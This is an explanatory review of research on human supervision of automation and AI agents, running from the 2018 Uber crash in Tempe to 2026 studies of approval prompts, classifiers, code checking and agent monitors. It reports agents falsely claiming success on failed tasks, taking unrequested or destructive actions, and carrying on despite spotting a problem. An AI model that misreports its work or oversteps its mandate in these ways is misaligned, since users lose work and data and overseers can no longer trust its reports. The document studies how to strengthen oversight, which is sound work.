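On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and a camera that faced the operator. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives these times:

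| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The car detects an object but does not recognise it as a pedestrian |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and the pedestrian is where an attentive driver would normally look |
| About 2 | Last moment at which full braking could stop the car in time |
| 1.2 | The car determines that a collision is imminent |
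| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |

The operator had a steering wheel, a brake and an unobstructed view. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. But the operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, long enough for a car at 45 miles per hour to travel about a third of a mile.

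The car did not make up for the operator's inattention. Its software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian and treated her as a new object each time, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. When it did detect the danger, it delayed braking for one second, partly to give the operator a chance to take over. By then, even an immediate and perfect response to an alarm could not have stopped the car in time, although braking could have reduced the force of the impact.

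Lack of training was not the cause. The operator had completed a course of at least three weeks that covered pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and had driven the route 73 times in automated mode. The company had given her an award for her performance.

Uber had removed other protections. It had disabled Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving to avoid possible radar interference. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Supervisors could have used camera recordings to catch operators using their phones, but they rarely reviewed them. When they did, usually after someone had reported a problem, they found violations. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company identified 18 operators who had broken the phone policy.

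The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system, and named Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. It called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Moray and Inagaki's defence of people who look away from reliable automation is hard to apply here, because watching was the operator's main job and a few seconds of inattention could be fatal. Their criticism of system design still applies, since Uber relied on one operator's constant attention and hardly ever checked whether she was watching.

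### What driver monitoring can add

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. It also installed a camera system that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the driver looked away from the road for several seconds. The NTSB said these changes began to address the failures in oversight, but it had no data on how many more hazards drivers then caught.

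In Tempe, the operator looked down about six seconds before impact, and full braking had to start about two seconds before it. A chime would have had to sound early enough for her to look up, understand the situation and brake within the four seconds between. A system that waited three or four seconds before sounding would probably have come too late for that last glance, but it could have interrupted her earlier 26.5-second glance. The report to a supervisor might also have led Uber to take her off the road before the crash.

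The NTSB found driver inattention and overreliance on automation among the causes of two crashes of partially automated cars, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. After the Florida crash, it asked six manufacturers to develop better ways to sense whether drivers were engaged and to alert them when they were not. California's 2026 regulations state a test driver's duties more clearly. According to the DMV, the driver must monitor the surroundings, the vehicle and the automated system, and be able to take over immediately.

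A written requirement to watch the road doesn't ensure that drivers do so. A camera can check where a driver is looking but not what the driver has understood. OpenAI's Watch Mode for browser agents has a similar limit.

### What carries over to AI agents

The hospital evidence applies best to agents that warn about specific dangers. If an automated check flags a command because it would delete a customer database, the user is in much the same position as a doctor reading an alert. The Dutch trial gives some reason to show only the serious warnings. Prompts that appear before every command give the user less reason to expect a problem, so users may catch a smaller share of problems than doctors do. A user who turns on auto-approve is closer to the operator in Tempe, because the agent keeps going unless the user notices something wrong.

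Responding to an approval prompt is easier than intervening in the two to four seconds available in Tempe, because the prompt will usually wait while the user reads it. Stopping an agent that is already running is more like the Tempe case, since a command can delete files faster than a person can reach the stop button. Watching closely helps little then unless the user can see what the agent is about to do.

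Doctors are also trained to make the decisions that trigger alerts, and they know why they placed the order. Someone using a coding agent may not understand the command on the screen, let alone be able to judge it. But a doctor who heeds an alert has to give up their own decision, while a user who refuses an agent's action is rejecting someone else's. This may make doctors more reluctant to stop than users are, though neither set of records includes a test of this. Training can improve a person's judgement, but the Tempe operator stopped watching the road even though she had taken a training course.

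Hospitals also have time to correct some mistakes after an override. In the intensive care study, the patient never received the drug after about a third of the overridden alerts. A driver cannot undo a collision. AI agents take both reversible and irreversible actions, sometimes within one task. A programmer who approves a bad edit can restore an earlier version of the file, but cannot make a password secret again after the agent has posted it publicly.

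## Experiments that plant an error and count who catches it

Experimenters who plant known errors can count both the catches and the misses, so they can measure the catch rate, which logs don't show. Planting errors also makes rare ones practical to study. If two in every 1,000 actions are dangerous, as in the earlier examples, graders would have to read more than 500,000 logged actions to find as many dangerous ones as Anthropic planted in a single experiment.

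The weakness of the method is that the experimenter chooses the errors. Suppose real errors are of several kinds, kind k makes up a share qₖ of them, and people catch a share sₖ of that kind. Then

catch rate = Σ qₖsₖ.

An experiment can measure each sₖ, but the shares qₖ have to come from real work. The experimenter also sets the base rate of errors, usually far higher than in ordinary use, and people who often see errors may start to look for them. Some experimenters count only the catches, which leaves the false-stop rate unknown.

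### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage. Anthropic also ran the classifier from Claude Code's auto mode on the same commands.

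The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers refused six that the classifier allowed. That leaves 137 commands that both stopped and 110 that both allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
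|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%, compared with nearly 15% of those it blocked. If their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they should have caught about 16 of the 116, so the commands the classifier missed were probably also harder for people to recognise. Stopping every command that either the testers or the classifier flagged would have raised the catch rate only from the classifier's 89.0% to 89.6%.

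The results would be much worse if the classifier only flagged commands for a person who could overrule it. If that person answered as these testers did, the arrangement would stop only the 137 commands that the classifier flagged and the testers rejected, 13% of the total. People would probably take more care over a command that came with a warning, but the hospital records show that they often override warnings.

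### Whether fifty prompts wear people down

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed flat, which suggests that the later commands were not simply harder to recognise.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. It shows whether answering earlier prompts made people careless, as the older research on long watches would suggest, only if the experimenters chose the command's position at random. Anthropic says that the swap came "partway through each session" and does not mention randomisation.

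The difference could be large. If the swap came after a fixed time, say half an hour, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would be the fastest clickers. They might have refused just as few dangerous commands at the start. Some tasks may also produce more prompts than others.

Even with random placement, part of the fall could be testers sensibly adjusting to how rare dangerous commands seem. After five harmless prompts, a tester who started with no idea how common dangerous commands were might reasonably estimate a one in seven chance that the next one was dangerous. After 50, the estimate would be one in 52. (Laplace's rule of succession gives 1/(n + 2) after n harmless cases.) Reading every prompt becomes less worthwhile as that estimate falls, though the harm from a single dangerous command may still outweigh the effort of reading them all.

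### How far the result applies to real users

Anthropic did not publish how often the testers or the classifier stopped harmless actions in the experiment. Without those rates, the testers' 13.6% is hard to interpret, because a tester who refused about one prompt in seven at random would have done as well. A classifier could likewise reach 89% by blocking nearly everything. Auto mode's classifier does not seem to do this. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that an earlier version had blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a test on 10,000 real actions by its own staff.

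The testers were also not working on their own code. They had no database to lose and no colleagues to answer to, which may have made them more careless than a developer with a live project. Knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Their background is unclear, because the text calls them "professional testers" and Anthropic's chart calls them developers.

Testers working on an unfamiliar project also lack a real user's knowledge of what a request was meant to allow. When Anthropic examined real dangerous actions that the classifier had let through, it found that in most cases the classifier had identified the danger but misread something the user said as permission. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed code changes, and the classifier treated this as permission for a forced push, which overwrites a project's shared history. The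 user would have known whether the request covered that. Users may therefore catch a larger share of the classifier's misses in their own projects than the testers, who caught 6 of 116.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it chose both the commands and the comparison. A classifier built to block destructive actions is better suited to catching commands that are "clearly dangerous" in any context than commands that are dangerous only in a particular project. Anthropic also doesn't say how many different commands it used. If there were only a dozen or so, one or two difficult ones could account for most of the 116 misses, and the 89% estimate would be less precise than one would expect from the number of testers.

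Even allowing for these objections, 13.6% is not good supervision. The figure would mislead about ordinary users only if they were several times as attentive as people who knew they were being evaluated. They might be that attentive when the project is their own, but the 97% approval rate in the logs doesn't suggest that they are.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, only from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 might be overwriting a scratch file, 7 deleting rows from a live database, and 10 leaking a company's entire source code.

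In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent did something harmful at severity level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

The comparison is observational because users chose their own mode. Auto mode was not yet the default, and Anthropic advised people to keep reviewing actions themselves when changing important live systems. If they followed that advice, manual sessions contained more of the work in which an error could reach level 7. This difference in work would not explain the gap at the lower levels as easily.

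The flagging could also distort the comparison. Suppose users ran the same number of sessions in each mode, and 63 in each involved serious harm. If the safety systems flagged all of these plus enough harmless sessions to total 1,000 in manual mode and 2,600 in auto mode, serious harm would appear in 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto sessions, even though it was equally common in both modes. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions were flagged or what caused a flag.

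The 6.3% also doesn't measure how often people approve harmful actions, because manual mode applies a user's allow-rules and some of the harmful actions may have run without a prompt. Auto mode sets aside the broadest of those rules and checks the actions they would have exempted, so part of its advantage may come from examining more actions rather than from judging them better. The comparison is consistent with the tester experiment, but it would be weak evidence on its own.

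### Where checking breaks down

Refusing a command takes a few seconds, but checking finished work takes longer and can fail in more ways. *Looks Fine to Me* shows at which point checking fails. In the main experiment, 36 people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others, it had an obvious defect that made the supplied tests fail. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, so the code passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements.

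One task was to add up members' charges at a gym-like business, minus refunds. The defective code ignored refunds. A participant could expose the error by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero, or by reading the code closely. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent in general terms to "check" its work would not reveal it.

The instructions warned that the supplied tests covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers recorded these actions and traced what happened to each silent defect. Of the 72 tasks with a silent defect, 71 had a usable outcome.

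| Stage | Tasks | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's code contained a silent defect | 71 | – |
| The participant checked beyond the required tests | 65 | 92% |
| They checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 62% |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 88% |
| They recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
| They fixed it | 26 | 87% |

Participants fixed two more defects in another way, bringing the total to 28 and the catch rate to 39%. According to the researchers' main account, both fixes came from reading and editing the code directly, but a caption attributes one to a general check.

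The largest loss came from checks that weren't specific to the task. In 23 tasks, participants only reran an example or asked the agent a general question. If those checks had been task-specific and had succeeded as often as the others, the total would have risen from 28 to about 43. Perfect performance at all the later stages would have raised it to 42. Persuading everyone to check would have helped much less, because only six participants ran nothing beyond the required tests.

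In five tasks, the participant had the evidence in front of them but did not understand it, so a tool that generated better tests would not have been enough. In four more, the participant recognised the defect but failed to fix it, which would count as an intervention in a log but not as an error catch.

Catch rates ranged from 75% for the refund task to 8% (one of 12 participants) for a task about merging overlapping classes in a timetable, where a single wrong comparison sign also merged classes that ran back to back. The overall rate of 39% would therefore have been quite different with another six defects, and there is no reason to think that these six represent the errors agents make in practice.

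The setting was also unusually favourable to catching errors. The agent's first attempt was wrong in four of the six tasks, which gave participants good reason to be suspicious. However, some said that the tasks felt unimportant and that they would have checked real work more carefully. The researchers do not report how often participants damaged correct code while looking for faults, so the number of errors caught cannot be compared with a false-stop rate.

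### Confidence, skill and time

Participants who missed a defect rarely suspected it. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the finished work at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was also high when they caught the defect, so a supervisor could not have used confidence ratings to choose which work to recheck.

Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves nearly a point more thorough on the task where they caught it. However, they gave these ratings afterward, and someone who has just found a bug has good reason to feel thorough. The researchers learned little from comparing one person's rating with another's.

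Programming skill made a clear difference, although the groups were small. The six beginners caught 17% of silent defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents had no measurable effect. People who delegate work to agents every day may get plenty of practice at giving instructions but very little at finding faults, since they will never find out about many of the faults they miss.

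Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. The first figure includes time spent repairing and retesting the code after finding the defect, so the gap does not mean that another five minutes would have led participants to catch the defects they missed. A fairer comparison would stop timing when participants recognized the defect.

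People who caught a defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. Those who caught it may have been reading or thinking during that time, as may some of the users who appear idle in Copilot's logs. Typing speed, cursor movement, eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish catches from misses.

After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had actually performed, and their catch rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. About 92% of tasks included extra checks in both rounds, but in the second round more participants recognised the defect when they checked. Practice, the feedback and suspicion may all have helped. One participant said the results made him think "there might be a trap in the questions".

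A visible failure seemed to have a shorter effect. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failing tests, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. It seems that a failure makes people more alert and one success is enough to relax them again.

Eleven tasks done by six people are weak evidence for this conclusion. Different tasks also appeared in different positions, although the difference in catch rates remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. The published counts add up to 13 catches among the 35 silent defects that came after a visible failure, but the study's overall catch rate of 40% implies 14. One of its significance tests matches 13 catches out of 24 in the first group, so the missing catch probably belongs there, which would slightly widen the difference. The researchers call the result suggestive, and a larger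 trial that varied only the gap between the visible failure and the silent defect would be easy to run.

### Judging a single line of code

Reviewing a whole program is hard, so some researchers have proposed that people instead review short statements about what it should do. A programmer can write these as assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error if a stated condition is false. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could tell good assertions from bad ones. They showed ten functions to each of 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of whom were professional developers. Every function came with an assertion written by a language model, and about half of the assertions were wrong.

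The programmers recognised 49.0% of the wrong assertions and accepted 73.9% of the correct ones. In the terms used for agents, the catch rate was 49% and the false-stop rate 26%. Reporting both rates is more informative than reporting catches alone, because flipping a coin would have caught about as many errors but rejected half of the correct assertions instead of about a quarter.

Participants did worst on a function that returns the items two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. The wrong assertion looked sensible but failed if an item appeared twice in the first list, so readers had to think of such an input to find the error. Only 10% of those who saw the wrong assertion noticed the error, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it. In ten follow-up interviews, people did best when they could compare an assertion with the written description clause by clause,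 for example when the description required whole numbers and the assertion never checked for them.

As in *Looks Fine to Me*, participants' confidence was close to 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. They spent an average of 123 seconds when they caught a wrong assertion and 97 seconds when they missed one. Participants here only had to give a verdict, so the extra time cannot have gone on repairs, which makes the result better evidence that catching errors takes longer thought. Explanations in plain English did not improve accuracy overall.

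Unlike in *Looks Fine to Me*, experience did not predict success. Both results may hold if a minimum of skill is essential but further years add little. Most of the 86 participants had one to ten years of experience, whereas the lowest group in *Looks Fine to Me* could write only simple scripts. The skill effect in *Looks Fine to Me* could also be partly chance, because the study compared so few beginners and experts. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models may make fewer errors, but those errors may be no easier to see.

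A false-stop rate of 26% would be a serious problem where errors are rare. Half the assertions in the experiment were wrong, and about 65% of the programmers' objections were justified. If one in 100 were wrong and people judged them in the same way, fewer than 2% of their objections would be justified. Most people would presumably start to object less often and so catch fewer errors.

Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, planted errors while students were doing ordinary programming, instead of asking them for verdicts. They built a tool that suggested one line of code at a time, which students could accept with the Tab key. Occasionally it suggested a line that did not fit, such as one that lowered a counter the student needed to raise. The students did not know about these attention checks, and they failed a check if they accepted the line unchanged.

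Among the 55 students, those who accepted more suggestions with Tab also failed more checks, with a correlation of 0.73. Part of this correlation is built into the measure, because a student who accepts every suggestion also accepts the planted lines. Students who waited longer before acting failed somewhat fewer checks, but the correlation was only −0.26, which could be chance in a sample of 55.

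Failing the checks correlated only weakly (−0.17) with the number of tests a student's program passed. Hutchison and colleagues recorded only what students did immediately after accepting a line, so a student who accepted the wrong line and corrected it ten minutes later still counted as having failed. A late correction can still catch the error in code that nobody has run yet, but it would be useless for a command that deletes files. Accepting first and checking afterwards may therefore be harmless in an editor and dangerous at an approval prompt.

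### Why the catch rates differ so much

The catch rates in these experiments run from 13.6% to about half, but *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found a higher one. Its participants, who did not work in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked those seven 59.6% of the time and allowed the actions that the tasks required 94.1% of the time, so their false-stop rate was about 6%.

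Catch rates alone are a poor basis for comparison because they also depend on how readily people object. The measure d′ from signal detection theory separates the ability to spot errors from the readiness to object, and is zero for someone who objects at random. The table shows d′ calculated from the overall rates. The false-stop rate for Anthropic's testers is taken from real users, who refuse 3% of prompts, and the rate for the classifier is the 0.4% from March.

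| | Share of items that were wrong | Catch rate | False-stop rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One per session | 13.6% | 3% (assumed) | 0.8 |
| Programmers judging assertions | About half | 49.0% | 26.1% | 0.6 |
| Yan's participants | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% | 1.8 |
| Anthropic's classifier | One per session | 89% | 0.4% (earlier test) | 3.9 |

If the assumed 3%, a borrowed figure, is about right, the testers were no worse at telling good from bad than the programmers, who caught more than three times as many errors. The testers were much less willing to object. With the same ability and the programmers' false-stop rate, they would have caught about 56% of the dangerous commands but refused one harmless prompt in four. A tester who read nothing and one who read everything but hesitated to object could also produce the same averages, and they would need different remedies.

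The programmers were understandably readier to object than the testers. Their only task was to judge whether each assertion was correct, and half the assertions were wrong. The testers were trying to get coding done and had seen only harmless prompts before the planted one.

Yan's participants also had judging as their main task, in a session of about 11 minutes, but they were much better at it than the programmers. The prompts described each action in everyday language, including any amount of money or recipient, and nobody needs technical training to decide whether an agent should post their travel plans in public. Only 21% approved that post, while 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. Yan counted approving the call as a miss because the user had not requested it, but many people would be glad of it. Excluding the call, participants blocked 68% of the unrequested actions.

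## Experiments on what the interface shows and when it asks

If plain wording helped Yan's participants judge an agent's actions, developers could raise the catch rate by changing what the user sees or when the agent stops to ask. But a new interface can have several effects that are easy to confuse. It may change *exposure*, meaning how many mistakes the agent makes in the first place. It may help the user notice a mistake, or correct one they have noticed. It may also just make reviewing faster, or make the user more confident. Only the first three reduce harm directly:

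harmful mistakes = mistakes made × (1 − P(notices) × P(corrects, having noticed)).

### Preventing mistakes and correcting them

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent, with 48 participants on live websites. The strategies differed in how the user and the agent divided the work and in how closely the user was involved. The choice of strategy affected how many problematic actions users encountered more reliably than whether they stopped or repaired the ones they could see. Agents took problematic actions at a lower rate under the plan-based strategies.

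Exposure can matter a lot, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent takes 20 problematic actions in 100 tasks and users correct 30% of them, so 14 do harm. If reviewing a plan first halves the number of problematic actions and users still correct 30%, seven do harm. Without the plan review, users would have to correct 65% of the 20 to get the same reduction.

A catch rate would not show this improvement, because it includes only errors that occur. In the example, the catch rate is 30% with or without the plan. The number of corrections falls from six to three, which could look like a decline in vigilance.

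The evidence on exposure is probably also stronger than the evidence on correction. A strategy that prevents problematic actions leaves fewer of them for users to correct, so a study of 48 people could easily miss a modest improvement in correction.

Chen and colleagues also found that even when people had the right controls, whether they intervened depended partly on whether they could tell, while the agent was running, that a risky moment called for their judgement. No strategy was best on every subjective rating, and the clearest differences between contexts were in participants' trust in the agent.

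### What people miss in a full log

The usual way to help users notice mistakes is to show them everything the agent does. Magentic-UI, a browser agent from Microsoft, lists its plan and every action, with summaries and screenshots. Users can edit the plan or take over the browser, and must approve irreversible actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

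In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They asked the agent to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart, list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Of the 31 attempts that finished, 16 ended with a wrong result: one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations.

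In the most common aquarium error, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. This happened to six participants. The log helped three notice the error, but none of them reached the right answer.

Reading the log more carefully would not always have helped. One participant, who ordered side dishes with the pizza, believed the log when it recorded three items added to the cart, but the cart contained only two. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, remarked that this "kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust it anyway.

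Many participants called the log verbose or repetitive, and some found it hard to catch up after looking away. Because everyone had the full log, the study can't show whether it helped them catch errors. It does show that people can miss many errors even when they have a complete record of an agent's actions and already know how agents work.

### Three shorter summaries

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand:

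- The *flowchart* showed the agent's main steps in order.
- The *citation* version explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
- The *specification* listed what had to be true for the answer to be right, such as a train search being set to Friday, and the assumptions the agent had made, such as a museum member bringing no guests.

Participants judged finished answers to research questions. They saw two wrong answers and one right answer with each summary, and they could also open the full log. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

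| | Wrong answers recognised, of 23 | Right answers not accepted, of 12 | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 (39%) | 1 | 390 seconds |
| Citation | 12 (52%) | 2 | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 (65%) | 0 | 525 seconds |

The specification seems to have helped people notice errors but slowed them down. But each summary was used with different tasks, so the specification's two wrong answers may have been easier to recognise. The times are also rough, since participants were thinking aloud as they worked.

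Participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did worst. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. But an agent can take sensible steps and still make a mistake, for instance by opening the right page and reading the wrong line, and a flowchart leaves out that kind of detail. The specification showed one participant what the agent could not find, which the other two summaries had not.

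Participants' overall preferences were a poor guide to which displays they thought helped them check. On average, the 12 participants ranked the original log last for overall preference, but the eight who also ranked the displays by how much they helped with validation put it first.

### A faster review that left people overconfident

The third study tested a new interface that combined the specification with the full log. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the original one. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per task and could use a web browser freely.

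Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the results as *Hedges' g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

g = J × (average with new design − average with old design) / s

Here s is the standard deviation combined across the two conditions, and J is a correction slightly below 1 that stops small samples from exaggerating the difference. Participants who recognised a wrong answer took an average of 229.6 seconds with the new design and 270.8 with the old one. The combined standard deviation was about 62 seconds. Dividing the difference of −41.2 by 62 and applying the correction gives a g of about −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

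| | Old design | New design | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Share of all judgements that were correct | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The intervals show that a study of 12 people can establish little. The time saving is probably real, but the data are also compatible with no saving. The true effect on accuracy could be anything from a moderate loss to a large gain. Only the interval for confidence excludes zero, and only just. The intervals for time and confidence are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the judgements as independent although the same 12 people made them. A study that gave each interface to a separate group would need about 485 people per group to have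 an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.18.

The small gain in accuracy came from participants wrongly rejecting fewer right answers. They rejected two of the 24 right answers with the old design and none with the new one. Judging from the published averages, they recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each design. In a sample this small, the true catch rates could still differ by more than 25 percentage points in either direction.

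With the new design, people were about as confident in the wrong answers they accepted as in the right ones, which is more troubling than the change in their average confidence. They rated their confidence at 4.8 on average for wrong answers and 4.7 for right ones. With the old design, the ratings were 3.6 and 5.0, so a supervisor could have used low confidence to choose which answers to recheck.

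The checklist is a likely cause. The researchers filled it in from the agent's log, so if the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the user saw a green tick beside it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these ticks may have increased confidence. Such a tick looks like a second check, but it only repeats the agent's log. The researchers also prepared the highlights and checklists by hand, and a product that generated them automatically might add more mistakes.

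### Why an agent's success report is a weak cue

An agent's own account can be almost useless for telling whether it succeeded. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) ran an agent on 361 desktop tasks from OSWorld, a standard benchmark. The agent fully solved 290 tasks and failed 71. It ended 64 of the failures by claiming success, and in 61 of those it mentioned no obstacle. Of the other seven failures, six ran out of steps and a content filter stopped one. The agent could have declared failure at any time, but never did in about 9,100 calls to the model.

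Few of these failed tasks came close to passing. The benchmark gives partial credit, and the published scores imply that the average failed task earned about 13% of the available marks.

The agent's claims of success were correct 267 times out of 331, or 80.7% of the time. But the agent solved 80.3% of all tasks, so a user learned almost nothing from reading a claim. The agent claimed success in 92% of the runs that succeeded and 90% of those that failed, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.02, where a ratio of exactly 1 would make the claim worthless as evidence.

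Kumar and colleagues found a similar pattern in a much weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, although its claims were somewhat more informative. It solved 32.1% of the tasks, and its claims of success were right 44.9% of the time. The study tested only two agents on one benchmark, so we can't infer from it how other products behave, and the researchers found no evidence that either agent was being strategically deceptive. But a message that a task is complete gives users a reason to stop checking even if the agent has failed, so its main effect may be on their confidence.

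The stronger agent's working notes were more useful than its final message. In one failed run, it wrote that it had been "going in circles" and later reported that it had finished. Phrases that signalled trouble or a change of approach appeared in 59 of the 71 failures and 131 of the 290 successes. Runs with such a phrase failed 31% of the time, compared with 7% for runs without one. Some of this difference arises because failed runs were longer and had more room for these phrases. An interface could show the phrases to the user alongside the final message.

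Failing tests are a stronger cue because they come from outside the agent, and participants in *Looks Fine to Me* readily noticed faulty code when the tests failed. CURA, the monitor after which the paper is named, tries to produce an outside warning when no test exists. At each step it combines several signs of trouble into a risk score, S, including changes of approach, unusual timing and unexpected screens. It then updates a running total, W:

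Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Sₜ − 0.5).

A single odd step therefore fades from the total, but a series of them pushes it over a threshold and triggers an alarm. At a setting meant to keep false alarms below 10%, CURA flagged 42.3% of failed runs, typically 31 steps before the end, and 6.6% of successful runs. At this agent's failure rate, about six in ten alarms would be correct. When a stronger AI model replanned the flagged tasks, the number of tasks solved rose from 290 to 305.

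No person took part in this experiment, so it shows that an alarm can create a well-timed opportunity to intervene but not that users would take it. A simpler alarm may also provide much of the benefit. In a comparison with the same limit on false alarms, CURA caught 41% of failures, while an alarm based only on how much text the agent had produced caught 34%. Unusually long runs are therefore worth checking. CURA was weak at detecting failures that happened quickly and without obvious signs, which are also likely to be the hardest for a person to notice.

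### Supervising an agent on manipulative pages

Sometimes the website misleads the agent. *Dark patterns* are designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing their data or a form that makes an optional account look compulsory. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 mock websites modelled on popular shopping, video and social media sites, each with one such pattern.

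They first tested six agents alone. Agents often avoided a trick without recognising it, for example by choosing the first reasonably priced product and so missing an emotional appeal elsewhere on the page. Some recognised a problem but carried on. For example, Claude 3.7 saw a duplicate item in its cart and went to checkout anyway.

Twenty-two people, who did not know that the study was about manipulation, then did eight tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's Operator on the other eight. To supervise, they watched a recording of Operator at work. They could pause it, signal approval by letting it continue, or signal disagreement by skipping the rest.

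People avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising, averaged over the 16 patterns. Tang and colleagues report an improvement in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their published rates show higher avoidance in ten, a tie at 100% in four and lower avoidance in two.

Much of the improvement may have come from Operator. When tested alone, it had avoided 11 of the patterns and paused to ask the user about the other five. The table gives the average avoidance rate for each group of patterns.

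| | People working alone | People supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 patterns Operator had avoided by itself | 90% | 98% |
| The 5 patterns at which Operator had paused to ask | 33% | 54% |

Supervised runs were therefore almost always safe where the agent could manage without help, but safe only about half the time where it left the decision to a person. Supervision still seems to have helped with some of these five patterns. Avoidance rose from 33% to 80% for the pre-ticked box and from 45% to 82% for a confusingly worded question, but it fell from 40% to 25% for the account that looked compulsory, perhaps because people are used to websites that require one. Each rate comes from only about a dozen people, so the differences between individual patterns are uncertain.

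Participants often avoided a trick through general caution. They ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, even if they had not spotted the manipulation. Every website contained a trick, so the experiment could not measure how often the same caution would have stopped harmless work.

Supervision also narrowed what people looked at. Some examined only the product the agent had selected, or the one tab it had opened, and missed manipulation elsewhere. One participant said of the agent's choice that they "did not even see other ones". People reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of supervised tasks and 59% of the tasks they did themselves. With at most 176 tasks in each condition, that difference could easily be chance, but participants also rated the pages as less deceptive when supervising. Tang and colleagues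 found that having to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its live actions increased participants' mental load. Participants also felt less in control when supervising.

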